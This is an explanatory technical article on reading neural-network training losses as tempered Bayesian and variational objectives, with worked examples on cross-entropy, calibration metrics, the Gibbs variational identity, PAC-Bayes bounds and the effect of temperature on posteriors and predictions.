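# Neural-network training losses as tempered Bayesian and variational objectives

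## Classification losses, posteriors and calibration

A neural-network classifier maps an input to a probability for each class on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which training adjusts to make a single number, the loss, small on a set of labelled examples. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all possible weight settings and revises it when data arrive. For the usual classification losses, researchers can rewrite the quantity that training minimises as a Bayesian objective, often with an extra number, the temperature, that sets how much the data count relative to the starting distribution.

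Training a neural network lowers a loss, and in some sense it also updates a belief, where "belief" means only a probability distribution over the weights. Explaining that sense requires some vocabulary, most of it older than neural networks.

### Cross-entropy as a likelihood

Given an input x, a classifier first computes one real number per class. These numbers, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

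pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Plenty of other functions would also produce positive numbers that sum to one. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, singles out softmax with one further requirement: choose the probabilities that maximise the average logit plus the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Softmax is the exact solution, a compromise between backing the high-scoring class and staying uncommitted. (Bayes's rule itself solves an optimisation problem of the same shape.)

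The obvious loss for a classifier is its number of mistakes. Gradient-based training can do almost nothing with it, because a tiny change in the weights hardly ever changes the count. Cross-entropy replaces the count with the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each correct label:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

where w stands for all the weights, n is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the correct label of example i. Now take the examples to be independent given the weights. The probability that the network gives to the whole set of labels is then the product of the individual probabilities. Statisticians call this product, read as a function of w, the likelihood, p(D | w), with D for the data. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

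n L(w) = −log p(D | w)

Cross-entropy is exactly the negative log-likelihood of the labels, up to the factor n, so lowering the cross-entropy raises the likelihood. This identity applies to language models as well as image labelling because, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, language models are also classifiers: x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

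### Prior, likelihood and posterior in a one-weight classifier

A simple spam filter looks for a single word and has one weight, w, which can take only three values. For an email containing that word, the logit for "spam" is w and the logit for "not spam" is 0. The prior, which is the distribution over weights before any data, puts half its probability on w = 0, where the two classes are equally likely. The data are four emails containing the word, three of which are spam.

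| Weight w | Probability of spam | Prior | Likelihood of the four labels | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.41 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1055 | 0.35 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.0729 | 0.24 |

The likelihood in the middle row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25. The last column comes from Bayes's rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To get the posterior, we multiply the prior by the likelihood in each row, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the column adds up to one. The posterior is the distribution over weights given the data.

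The same model and four emails give three different forecasts of whether a fifth email with the word is spam, depending on how the likelihood is used. The Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the three spam probabilities, weighted by the posterior: 0.41 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.90, or about 0.68. Minimising cross-entropy alone selects w = 1.10, the setting with the highest likelihood, which gives 0.75. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is w = 0, the setting with the highest posterior, which gives 0.50.

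A real network has too many possible weight settings to enumerate. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) therefore approximates the posterior predictive, which is an integral over all weight settings, by averaging the predictions of a finite sample of settings drawn approximately from the posterior. Even this takes a lot of computation, and much of the interest in interpreting ordinary training as inference comes from the hope of getting something similar with less.

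Here, "posterior" means the distribution over weights unless qualified. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use the word for a classifier's output, the probabilities of the classes given an input. A single network with fixed weights produces posteriors in their sense, even though it has no distribution over weights.

One more tool measures how far apart two distributions are. The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) of q from p is

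KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p)

with the sum running over all outcomes, or an integral in its place for continuous weights. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The spam filter's posterior lies only about 0.025 from its prior (with natural logarithms), so four emails have not moved it far. The order of the arguments matters. Between a forecast of 0.90 for spam and a forecast of 0.50, the divergence is 0.37 with the confident forecast first and 0.51 with it second. Two training objectives that both contain "a KL penalty" can therefore penalise different things.

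### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Experiments on calibration commonly report three scores, which measure different things.

Log loss is cross-entropy computed on held-out examples. A probability of 0.9 on the labelled class gives a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. The loss is infinite if the labelled class has probability zero, so a single mislabelled example can dominate the average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of log loss.

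The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 on the original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Lane notes that in modern usage the sum is divided by the number of classes, which would make this score 0.01. Brier scores from two papers can therefore be compared only when it is clear which scale each paper uses.

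Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to measure calibration alone. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

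Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives the identity that explains this for log loss, along with its Brier counterpart. The expected log loss equals the entropy of the true class distribution plus the KL divergence of that distribution from the forecast. The forecast affects only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the forecast matches the true distribution.

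ECE has no such property. If 60% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs 0.6 for that class has an ECE of zero. Lane adds that standard ECE looks only at the top-ranked class, that some bins may contain almost no data, and that the measured value falls as the test set grows even when the classifier's calibration stays the same. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should not be used to judge the quality of a classifier's probabilities, only to diagnose faults that a developer can then fix. Their argument is convincing for choosing between two classifiers, but calibration does answer the narrower question of whether a user can take an output of 0.8 at face value. It still needs to be reported with log loss or the Brier score, because the constant classifier gets a perfect score on calibration alone.

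### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A forecast of 0.68 for spam can be uncertain for two reasons. The word may appear in both kinds of email, or four emails may be too few to tell. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty from not knowing which model is right epistemic. More data of the same kind shrinks only the epistemic part. The aleatoric part, often called "irreducible", is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features can reduce it. For example, using the sender's address as another input would leave less noise in the outcome.

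In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the parameters after training, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that contrasts this usage with that of physicists. The posterior represents this uncertainty, and a popular formula uses it to split total predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The total is the entropy of the posterior predictive. The aleatoric part is the entropy of each weight setting's prediction, averaged over the posterior, and the epistemic part is the difference. For the spam filter, the total is 0.625, of which 0.559, about nine tenths, counts as aleatoric.

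Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would resolve, and that the estimate can be poor. In the spam filter example, if 90% of emails with the word are in fact spam, unlimited data would concentrate the posterior at w = 2.20 and reduce the entropy of the prediction to 0.325. A good part of the 0.559 that the formula counted as irreducible was therefore reducible. For an ordinary trained network, which has a single weight setting, the epistemic part is always zero, however little data the network has seen, because there is nothing to average over.

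### Three claims about trained classifiers

People who describe training as Bayesian may mean any of three things, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that the loss is a Bayesian objective written differently. In the standard case, given by Wenzel and colleagues, the loss is the mean cross-entropy plus a penalty on the weights equal to −(1/n) log p(w). Multiplying this loss by n gives −log p(D | w) − log p(w), which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. One can check such a claim by hand for each loss, and for some losses it fails or holds only in a limit.

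A further claim is that the trained network, or the process that trained it, approximates the posterior of that objective. Algebra cannot settle this claim, because a minimum is a single point while a posterior is a distribution, and two posteriors with the same peak can have very different widths. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) use stochastic gradient descent (the standard training algorithm, which follows the loss downhill on small random batches of data) with a penalty on large weights as their non-Bayesian baseline. They describe it as an approximation to the MAP estimate, which is only the peak of the posterior.

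The strongest claim is about trust: because the network approximates a posterior, its probabilities deserve to be taken at face value. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, come close to it when they write that the Bayesian paradigm "provides well-founded and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates", in contrast to the softmax outputs of a conventional network. The contrast has some basis. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than it was accurate. They explain that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. (Their networks date from 2017; Lane cites later work in which some newer architectures are among the best calibrated.)

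But Bayes's rule alone does not guarantee calibration. According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual conditions for preferring the exact Bayesian posterior are that the prior and likelihood are well specified and the inference is exact. In the spam filter example, if 60% of emails with the word are spam, no setting of w outputs 0.60. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no weight setting reproduces the process that generated the data. As emails accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the setting whose forecast has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, w = 0. The posterior predictive settles at 0.50, ten percentage points too low, even though every update follows Bayes's rule.

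### Three operations called temperature

Introducing a temperature T makes all three claims harder to assess, partly because "temperature" can refer to three different operations, two of which change the distribution over weights.

Applied to the likelihood alone, with the prior left as it is, the temperature gives a tempered posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)^(1/T)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total one". Applied to the prior as well, it gives what the literature calls a cold posterior when T is below 1:

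p(w | D) ∝ [p(w) × p(D | w)]^(1/T)

The third operation leaves the weights alone. A logit temperature divides a trained network's logits before the softmax and so changes only its predictions:

p = softmax(z / T)

In each case, probabilities are raised to the power 1/T. For the two posteriors, these are probabilities of the data. For the logits, Mattei and Loureiro show that they are the class probabilities, which are then rescaled. T = 1/2 squares the probabilities, T = 2 takes their square roots, and T = 1 leaves them unchanged, which gives Bayes's rule for the two posteriors.

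Names and symbols vary between papers. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) separates "tempered" from "cold" as above, while Wenzel and colleagues also use "tempering" for raising the whole posterior to a power. Some authors write the power as τ or η, so that η = 1/T. Others put a weight λ or β, equal to T, on a KL penalty. Mattei and Loureiro's β multiplies the logits and equals 1/T, so a large β means a low temperature in their notation but a high one when β is the KL weight.

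## Bayes's rule as the solution of a minimisation problem

Each tempered posterior is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions over the weights, it has the best trade-off between a low average loss and closeness to the prior, and the temperature is the price of moving away from the prior. Let ℓ(w) be the total loss of weight setting w on the training data, p(w) the prior and q(w) any distribution over weights. The quantity to minimise, by choosing q, is

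F(q) = E_q[ℓ(w)] + T · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. With the first term alone, the best q would put all its probability on the setting with the lowest loss. With the second alone, it would be the prior.

### Deriving the minimiser

Write both terms as sums over w and take T outside:

F(q) = T Σ q(w) [ log(q(w) / p(w)) + ℓ(w)/T ]

Because ℓ(w)/T equals −log exp(−ℓ(w)/T), the bracket collapses into one logarithm:

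F(q) = T Σ q(w) log( q(w) / [p(w) exp(−ℓ(w)/T)] )

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Call its total Z = Σ p(w) exp(−ℓ(w)/T), and divide by it to get a proper distribution, q*(w) = p(w) exp(−ℓ(w)/T) / Z. Putting Z q*(w) in the denominator gives

F(q) = T · KL(q ‖ q*) − T log Z

Only the KL divergence depends on q, and it is zero only at q = q*, so q* is the unique minimiser and the lowest value of the objective is −T log Z. The proof requires Z to be finite and positive, and for continuous weights integrals replace the sums. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, trace the result to two papers from 1975 and note that Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. The result is often called the Gibbs variational identity, and q* the Gibbs posterior or generalised Bayes posterior.

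Now let the loss be the negative log-likelihood, −log p(D | w). Then exp(−ℓ/T) is the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, and q* is the tempered posterior. At T = 1 it is the ordinary posterior and Z is p(D), the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood or the evidence. (A cold posterior solves the same problem with p(w)^(1/T), rescaled to sum to one, in place of the prior.)

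Training code usually minimises the mean loss rather than the total. For a mean loss, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives the objective for Bayes's rule as the mean negative log-likelihood plus KL(q ‖ p)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Adding the KL term without dividing it by n therefore sets the temperature T to n, which is 50,000 for a training set of 50,000 examples.

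### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose hypotheses A and B start with even odds. The observed data have probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, so the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1. Tempering raises this ratio to the power 1/T. The posterior odds for A are 8 to 1 at T = 1 (a probability of 0.889), 64 to 1 at T = 1/2 (0.985) and about 2.83 to 1 at T = 2 (0.739).

We can check that these are minimisers by computing the objective for several values of q, using the losses −log 0.8 = 0.223 and −log 0.1 = 2.303.

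| Probability q gives A | Expected loss | KL from prior | Objective, T = 1/2 | Objective, T = 1 | Objective, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.263 | 0.000 | 1.263 | 1.263 | 1.263 |
| 0.739 | 0.766 | 0.119 | 0.826 | 0.885 | **1.004** |
| 0.889 | 0.454 | 0.344 | 0.626 | **0.799** | 1.143 |
| 0.985 | 0.255 | 0.614 | **0.562** | 0.869 | 1.482 |
| 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.916 | 1.609 |

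The lowest entry in each of the last three columns is the one the formula predicts. At T = 1, this minimum equals −log Z, where Z = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Certainty in A has the lowest expected loss in the table, but at all three temperatures the reduction in expected loss is smaller than the increase in the KL term.

### Variational inference and the ELBO

For a neural network nobody can compute Z. Variational inference keeps the objective and shrinks the search, allowing only distributions q from a family Q that is easy to handle, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and variances. At T = 1 with a negative log-likelihood, the identity rearranges to

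log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The part in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It cannot exceed log p(D), because the last term is never negative. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from q to the posterior by the same amount.

In the example, suppose Q contains only the distributions that give A a probability of 0.500, 0.739 or 0.985. At T = 1, the best of these is the one that gives A a probability of 0.985, with an ELBO of −0.869. The log evidence is −0.799, and the gap of 0.070 is the KL divergence of this q from the true posterior. This q is considerably more concentrated on A than the true posterior is.

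Knoblauch and colleagues point out that standard variational inference by definition gives the best solution within Q, as measured by this objective, but that this solution may be a poor approximation to the posterior. For example, if the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 0 and Q contains only normals centred on −100 and 100, variational inference will return one of them. They doubt that a mean-field family, which treats the weights as independent, contains a meaningful approximation to most posteriors of interest.

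### Arguments for using other losses

The derivation used no special property of ℓ, so it gives the same form of update for any loss. Several authors have argued, for different reasons, that this is also the right update.

Zellner (1988) treats updating as information processing, with the prior and likelihood as inputs and a candidate posterior q and the evidence as outputs. The information in each is its logarithm averaged over q. Output minus input information is then KL(q ‖ posterior), so Bayes's rule is the only update for which the two are equal. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) mentions José Bernardo's objection that the information in a log prior and in a log-likelihood may not be compatible quantities. Zellner's argument also requires a probability model for the data, so it supports Bayes's rule but gives little justification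 for updating with other losses.

Bissiri and colleagues start from a case with no such model, in which an analyst wants to learn the median of a population and has prior beliefs about it, but does not know the population's shape. The median is the value of θ that minimises the expected value of |θ − x|, so this loss connects each observation x to the unknown θ without a likelihood. They argue that some rational update of the prior must exist and that it should be coherent, meaning that updating on two observations in turn should give the same result as updating on both at once, with their losses added. They choose the posterior that minimises expected loss plus some measure of distance from the prior, and prove that this measure must be the KL divergence for the update to be coherent. The posterior is then proportional to prior × exp(−loss).

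In the two-hypothesis setting, replacing the KL divergence with another measure can make the result depend on whether observations arrive together or in turn. If A and B start at even odds and each of two observations gives A a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1, the KL divergence at T = 1 gives A a probability of 0.881 in both cases. With the chi-squared divergence, Σ (q − p)²/p, in its place, A's probability is 0.750 if the observations arrive together and 0.742 if they arrive in turn.

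*Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) lists the theorem's conditions: losses must add across observations, the objective must have a unique minimum, coherence must hold for every prior, loss and dataset, and the distance must be a g-divergence, a class that includes both KL and chi-squared. The result is strong within that class, but an analyst with one prior and one fixed dataset may not care about coherence across other priors and datasets.

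Knoblauch and colleagues give up coherence deliberately. They argue that it is a reasonable demand only when the prior expresses real beliefs and computing power is unlimited, and that Bayesian neural networks meet neither condition. The usual prior makes every weight an independent standard normal variable. It therefore has a single peak and no dependence between layers, although researchers know that many different weight settings work equally well and that good values in one layer depend on the values in the layer before. Their proposal, the Rule of Three, lets the analyst choose the loss, the divergence from the prior and the family Q separately. A new loss can reduce the influence of outliers, and a new divergence can reduce the influence of a bad prior. (A Wasserstein distance appears in this role in the section on stochastic gradient descent.)

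They tested the recipe on 100 observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions. Swapping the labels of the two components does not change the likelihood, so the posterior has two equally good peaks, but the approximating family allowed only one. When they replaced the KL divergence *between q and the posterior* with a Rényi divergence, a related family of measures, the approximation settled between the peaks, at a value worse than those around it. When they made the same replacement *between q and the prior*, it stayed at one of the peaks. The experiment is a good reason to keep the loss and the penalty separate, though it is a small problem with a known answer.

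### PAC-Bayes bounds lead to the same minimiser

A different line of work reaches the same formula without mentioning belief. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits how much worse a predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The procedure it studies draws one weight setting at random from q and predicts with that. Write R(q) for the expected loss of this procedure on a new example and r(q) for its mean loss on the n training examples. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, begin with a bound by Olivier Catoni for losses between 0 and 1. In the version that corresponds to T = 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every q satisfies

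R(q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −r(q) − (KL(q ‖ p) + log(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − 1/e)

With 10,000 examples, a training loss of 0.10, a KL divergence of 500 from the prior and δ = 0.05, the expected loss on new examples is at most about 0.22. This bound rises with n r(q) + KL(q ‖ p), which is the objective F at T = 1, so the q with the lowest bound is proportional to prior × exp(−total loss). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, that q is the Bayesian posterior. Its objective value is −log p(D), so models with higher evidence p(D) get lower bounds. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) finds that the evidence and an older bound by David McAllester differ only in their complexity penalty, which is the KL divergence for the evidence and roughly the square root of KL/(2n) for McAllester's bound.

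Germain and colleagues also use a second bound, by Pierre Alquier and coauthors, in which the temperature can vary. For losses between a and b and a T fixed in advance, it becomes

R(q) ≤ r(q) + (T/n) [KL(q ‖ p) + log(1/δ)] + (b − a)²/(2T)

The minimiser is the generalised posterior at temperature T. At T = 1 the last term stays at (b − a)²/2 however much data there is, which makes the bound useless for many purposes. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.65 instead of 0.22. If T grows like √n, the bound tightens with more data, and the prior keeps more influence than it would under Bayes's rule. The temperature with the lowest bound need not predict best, because the bound is only an upper limit. Neural networks often do better with T below 1, as a later section describes.

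These guarantees hold for any prior fixed before seeing the data, even one that nobody believes. They require independent examples from a single distribution, and the two bounds above also require a bounded loss, which cross-entropy is not. Germain and colleagues first handle this by giving zero prior probability to any setting whose log-likelihood falls outside a fixed range. They then derive bounds for some unbounded losses under further assumptions.

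The bounds also apply to the average loss of single draws from the posterior, not to the loss of the posterior predictive. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) shows that, when the model is misspecified, lowering the average loss of single draws need not lower the loss of the posterior predictive. In the spam-filter example from the previous section, the true rate is 60%, but the posterior settles on a forecast of 0.50, which has an expected log loss of 0.693. A distribution with 60% on w = 0 and 40% on w = 1.10 gives an averaged forecast of 0.60. Single draws from it have a higher average loss, 0.707, but the averaged forecast has a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible. The ordinary posterior does not keep this mixture as data accumulate, because its objective includes only the losses of single draws.

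Masegosa proposes a bound with an extra term that rewards disagreement between draws, and *PAC^m-Bayes* (2020) uses a loss computed on several draws at once. Both change the objective and therefore the posterior that minimises it.

### What the form does not establish

Almost any distribution minimises F for some choice of loss. If r(w) is any distribution that is positive wherever the prior p(w) is, and the loss is defined as −T log(r(w)/p(w)), then the minimiser of F is r. This holds even if r was chosen at random, so showing that a training method minimises "loss plus KL" is weak evidence that its output is a rational belief. Any stronger claim has to be justified by the particular loss used.

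McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, state the condition exactly. The update prior × exp(−ℓ/T) agrees with ordinary Bayesian conditioning, for every possible dataset, if and only if

ℓ(w; D) = −T log p̃(D | w) + c(D)

for some genuine likelihood p̃ and some term c that does not depend on the weights. A genuine likelihood has to add up to one over all possible data, for every weight setting.

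When applied to tempering, the condition separates regression from classification. In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) remark that tempering a model with normal errors of fixed variance is standard Bayesian inference with a rescaled likelihood. Raising a normal density with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives a normal density with variance Tσ², times a constant that does not depend on the mean. The tempered posterior for such a regression is therefore an ordinary posterior with an assumed noise variance of Tσ² instead of σ².

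Cross-entropy satisfies the condition at T = 1 but generally fails it at other temperatures. At T = 1/2, the spam filter's three settings give "spam" and "not spam" squared probabilities of 0.25 and 0.25, 0.5625 and 0.0625, and 0.81 and 0.01. These pairs sum to 0.50, 0.625 and 0.82, and no pair of multipliers, one for each label, brings all three sums to one. So even for a single email, this tempered posterior is not the Bayesian posterior of any likelihood.

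When the condition fails, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing w at random. Here p(w) is a default and need not be anyone's belief. They prove that a decision-maker who ranks such rules by expected utility alone never needs to randomise, because some single w does at least as well. The last row of the table is an example, with an expected loss of 0.223. The spread of a decision posterior therefore comes from the KL penalty, and the amount of spread depends on T, which someone has to choose.

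Z also loses its meaning as evidence, because an arbitrary loss, unlike one derived from a likelihood, has no probabilities to fix its additive constant. Subtracting 0.223 from both losses in the example leaves every posterior unchanged but raises Z at T = 1 from 0.45 to 0.5625.

Coherence does not determine the temperature. If every loss is multiplied by the same 1/T, the exponentials still multiply, so the update remains coherent. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several ways to set the weight on the loss, w, which equals 1/T. In one of their examples, which groups sixteen southern US states by their presidential votes from 1900 to 1968, two reasonable settings of the same method gave weights of 0.0036 and 0.0012. They describe the weight as quite stable, but tripling it cubes the factor by which the data change the odds, for example from 8 to 512.

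An analyst also cannot put a prior on T and learn it from the same data as the weights. Lee and colleagues explain why this is not justified and use held-out data instead. One difficulty is that, when losses are positive, exp(−ℓ/T) increases with T, so treating it as a likelihood would favour a T so large that the data are ignored. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) reviews a range of competing rules, which the section on judging calibration discusses.

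### The reply from defenders of generalised Bayes

Bissiri and colleagues would answer that ordinary Bayesian inference has no advantage when its model is false. No parameter of a false model generated the data, so a posterior over its parameters cannot describe beliefs about which one did. A loss still defines a target, the w with the lowest expected loss, whether or not the model is true. They compare setting the weight on the loss to a familiar problem in health economics, where analysts have to put costs and health benefits on one scale. This reply is persuasive for neural networks, because hardly anyone thinks a particular setting of the network's weights generated the labels.

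McAlinn and Takanashi also defend the update, as a way of making decisions. If preferences are expressed as expected loss plus a penalty from the same broad class of divergences, and independent subproblems have independent solutions, then the penalty must be the KL divergence and the best rule is prior × exp(−ℓ/T). They warn that the independence assumption is unsuitable for ranking losses, dependent time series and other problems that do not split into separate parts.

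A further defence comes from online learning, where an algorithm predicts round by round without assuming that the data follow any distribution. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, studies the same exponential update over a set of competing predictors. In each round, the algorithm's excess loss over any chosen predictor equals an immediate penalty plus T times the reduction in the KL divergence from that predictor to the algorithm's current weights. (Balsubramani uses "temperature" for the learning rate, which is 1/T here.) Summed over all rounds at a fixed T, the second term is at most T log(1/p), where p is the predictor's prior weight. With 1,000 predictors of equal prior weight and T = 1, this bound is 6.9 units of loss, regardless of the sequence's length or source.

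This guarantee is a good reason to use the update for prediction, even if the analyst believes neither the prior nor the model. But it concerns accumulated loss, so it does not justify reading 0.739, 0.889 or 0.985 as the probability that hypothesis A is true. To read them that way, the analyst still needs a likelihood and a prior that they are prepared to defend.

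## What the temperature does to the posterior and to predictions

Lowering the temperature T usually narrows the posterior. It tends to affect predictions less, and the direction of that effect can depend on whether T acts on the likelihood alone or also on the prior.

### Tempered and cold posteriors compared

At T = 1/2, both kinds of posterior square the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting every observation twice. At T = 2, each observation counts as half of one. Only the cold posterior also raises the prior to the power 1/T.

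*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that a cold posterior is almost always a tempered posterior with a different prior. The power 1/T multiplies the variance of a normal prior by T, as it did for normal noise in the previous section. A cold posterior with a normal prior of variance σ² is therefore identical to a tempered posterior at the same T with prior variance Tσ². At T = 0.01, a prior standard deviation of 1 becomes 0.1. A uniform prior does not change. The equivalence fails if the powered prior integrates to infinity, as the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution does at T = 2.

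Suppose four measurements of an unknown quantity w average 1, and each has normal noise of variance 1. The prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| T | Tempered mean | Tempered variance | Cold mean | Cold variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.800 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
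| 10 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 2.000 |

The same pattern holds for any linear regression with a normal prior and normal noise of known variance. Dividing the whole log posterior by T multiplies the covariance by T but leaves the peak where it was. The peak of a normal distribution is also its mean, so the cold posterior keeps its mean. Tempering changes the balance between data and prior, so it also moves the mean. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* that the tempered mean is the ridge regression estimate. With unit variances for the noise and the prior, it minimises the mean squared error plus T/n times the sum of squared weights. In the table, T = 2 and n = 4 give a penalty coefficient of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.667.

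As T falls to zero, the tempered posterior collapses onto the maximum-likelihood value, here 1, and the cold posterior onto the MAP estimate, here 0.8. As T grows without limit, the tempered posterior approaches the prior, while the cold posterior keeps widening. At T = 10, the cold posterior's variance is twice the prior's, so raising T in this way can leave an analyst less certain than before seeing any data.

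The two operations can move a classifier's forecast in opposite directions. The spam filter with three possible weights forecast spam with probability 0.68 at T = 1. At T = 1/2, the tempered posterior gives 0.70 and the cold posterior gives 0.65. As T approaches 0, the tempered posterior's forecast approaches the maximum-likelihood forecast of 0.75, and the cold posterior's approaches the MAP forecast of 0.50. The choice may matter less for large networks. Kapoor and colleagues report that raising only the likelihood to a power reproduces the cold posterior effect, in which held-out predictions are best at some T below 1.

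### Seven heads in ten tosses

A coin example helps separate the spread of a posterior from its predictions. If the prior on θ, the probability of heads, is uniform and seven of ten tosses land heads, the tempered posterior is proportional to θ^(7/T) (1 − θ)^(3/T), so it is a Beta(1 + 7/T, 1 + 3/T) distribution. The cold posterior is the same because the prior is uniform.

| T | Posterior | Mean, or chance that the next toss is heads | Standard deviation | Chance that the next two are heads |
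|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | Beta(1, 1), the prior | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| 10 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.567 | 0.248 | 0.383 |
| 1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.462 |
| 0.1 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.487 |
| → 0 | all probability on 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.490 |

Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 cuts the posterior's standard deviation by about two thirds, but the forecast for the next toss moves only from 0.667 to 0.696. That forecast depends only on the posterior's mean.

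Forecasts of several tosses at once depend on the posterior's spread. The chance of two heads is the squared mean plus the variance, because both tosses share the same unknown θ. The difference between temperatures grows with the length of the run. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 5.5% at T = 1 and 3.2% at T = 0.1. Classifiers are usually scored on one label at a time, so their test scores barely reflect this difference.

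### Why the temperature fades from predictions as data accumulate

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n observations, using a flat prior. The tempered posterior for the mean is normal, centred on the sample average, with variance T/n. A new observation adds its own noise, so the posterior predictive has variance 1 + T/n. With n = 1,000, raising T from 0.01 to 100 makes the posterior's standard deviation a hundred times larger, from 0.003 to 0.316, but the predictive standard deviation rises only from 1.000 to 1.049.

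McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) simulated this model with 1,000 datasets, a flat or a weakly informative prior, and powers 1/T from 0.01 to 100. They measured the total variation distance between the posterior predictive and the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Once the power passed a threshold, raising it further barely changed the distance. The threshold appeared to shrink like 1/√n.

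The general result rests on two assumptions. The first is that, near the best parameter value θ*, a small change in the parameter produces a correspondingly small change in the model's predictions. The second is that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around θ* and the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to it. The model need not be correct, but if it is wrong, θ* is only the best value available.

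Under these assumptions, for all T in any fixed range that excludes zero and infinity, the posterior predictive approaches the "plug-in" prediction, which uses the maximum-likelihood estimate as if it were the truth. This happens because almost all of the posterior lies in a small ball around θ*, where every parameter gives nearly the same predictions as θ*, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is also close to θ*. The temperature changes how quickly the ball shrinks, but the predictions converge to the same limit.

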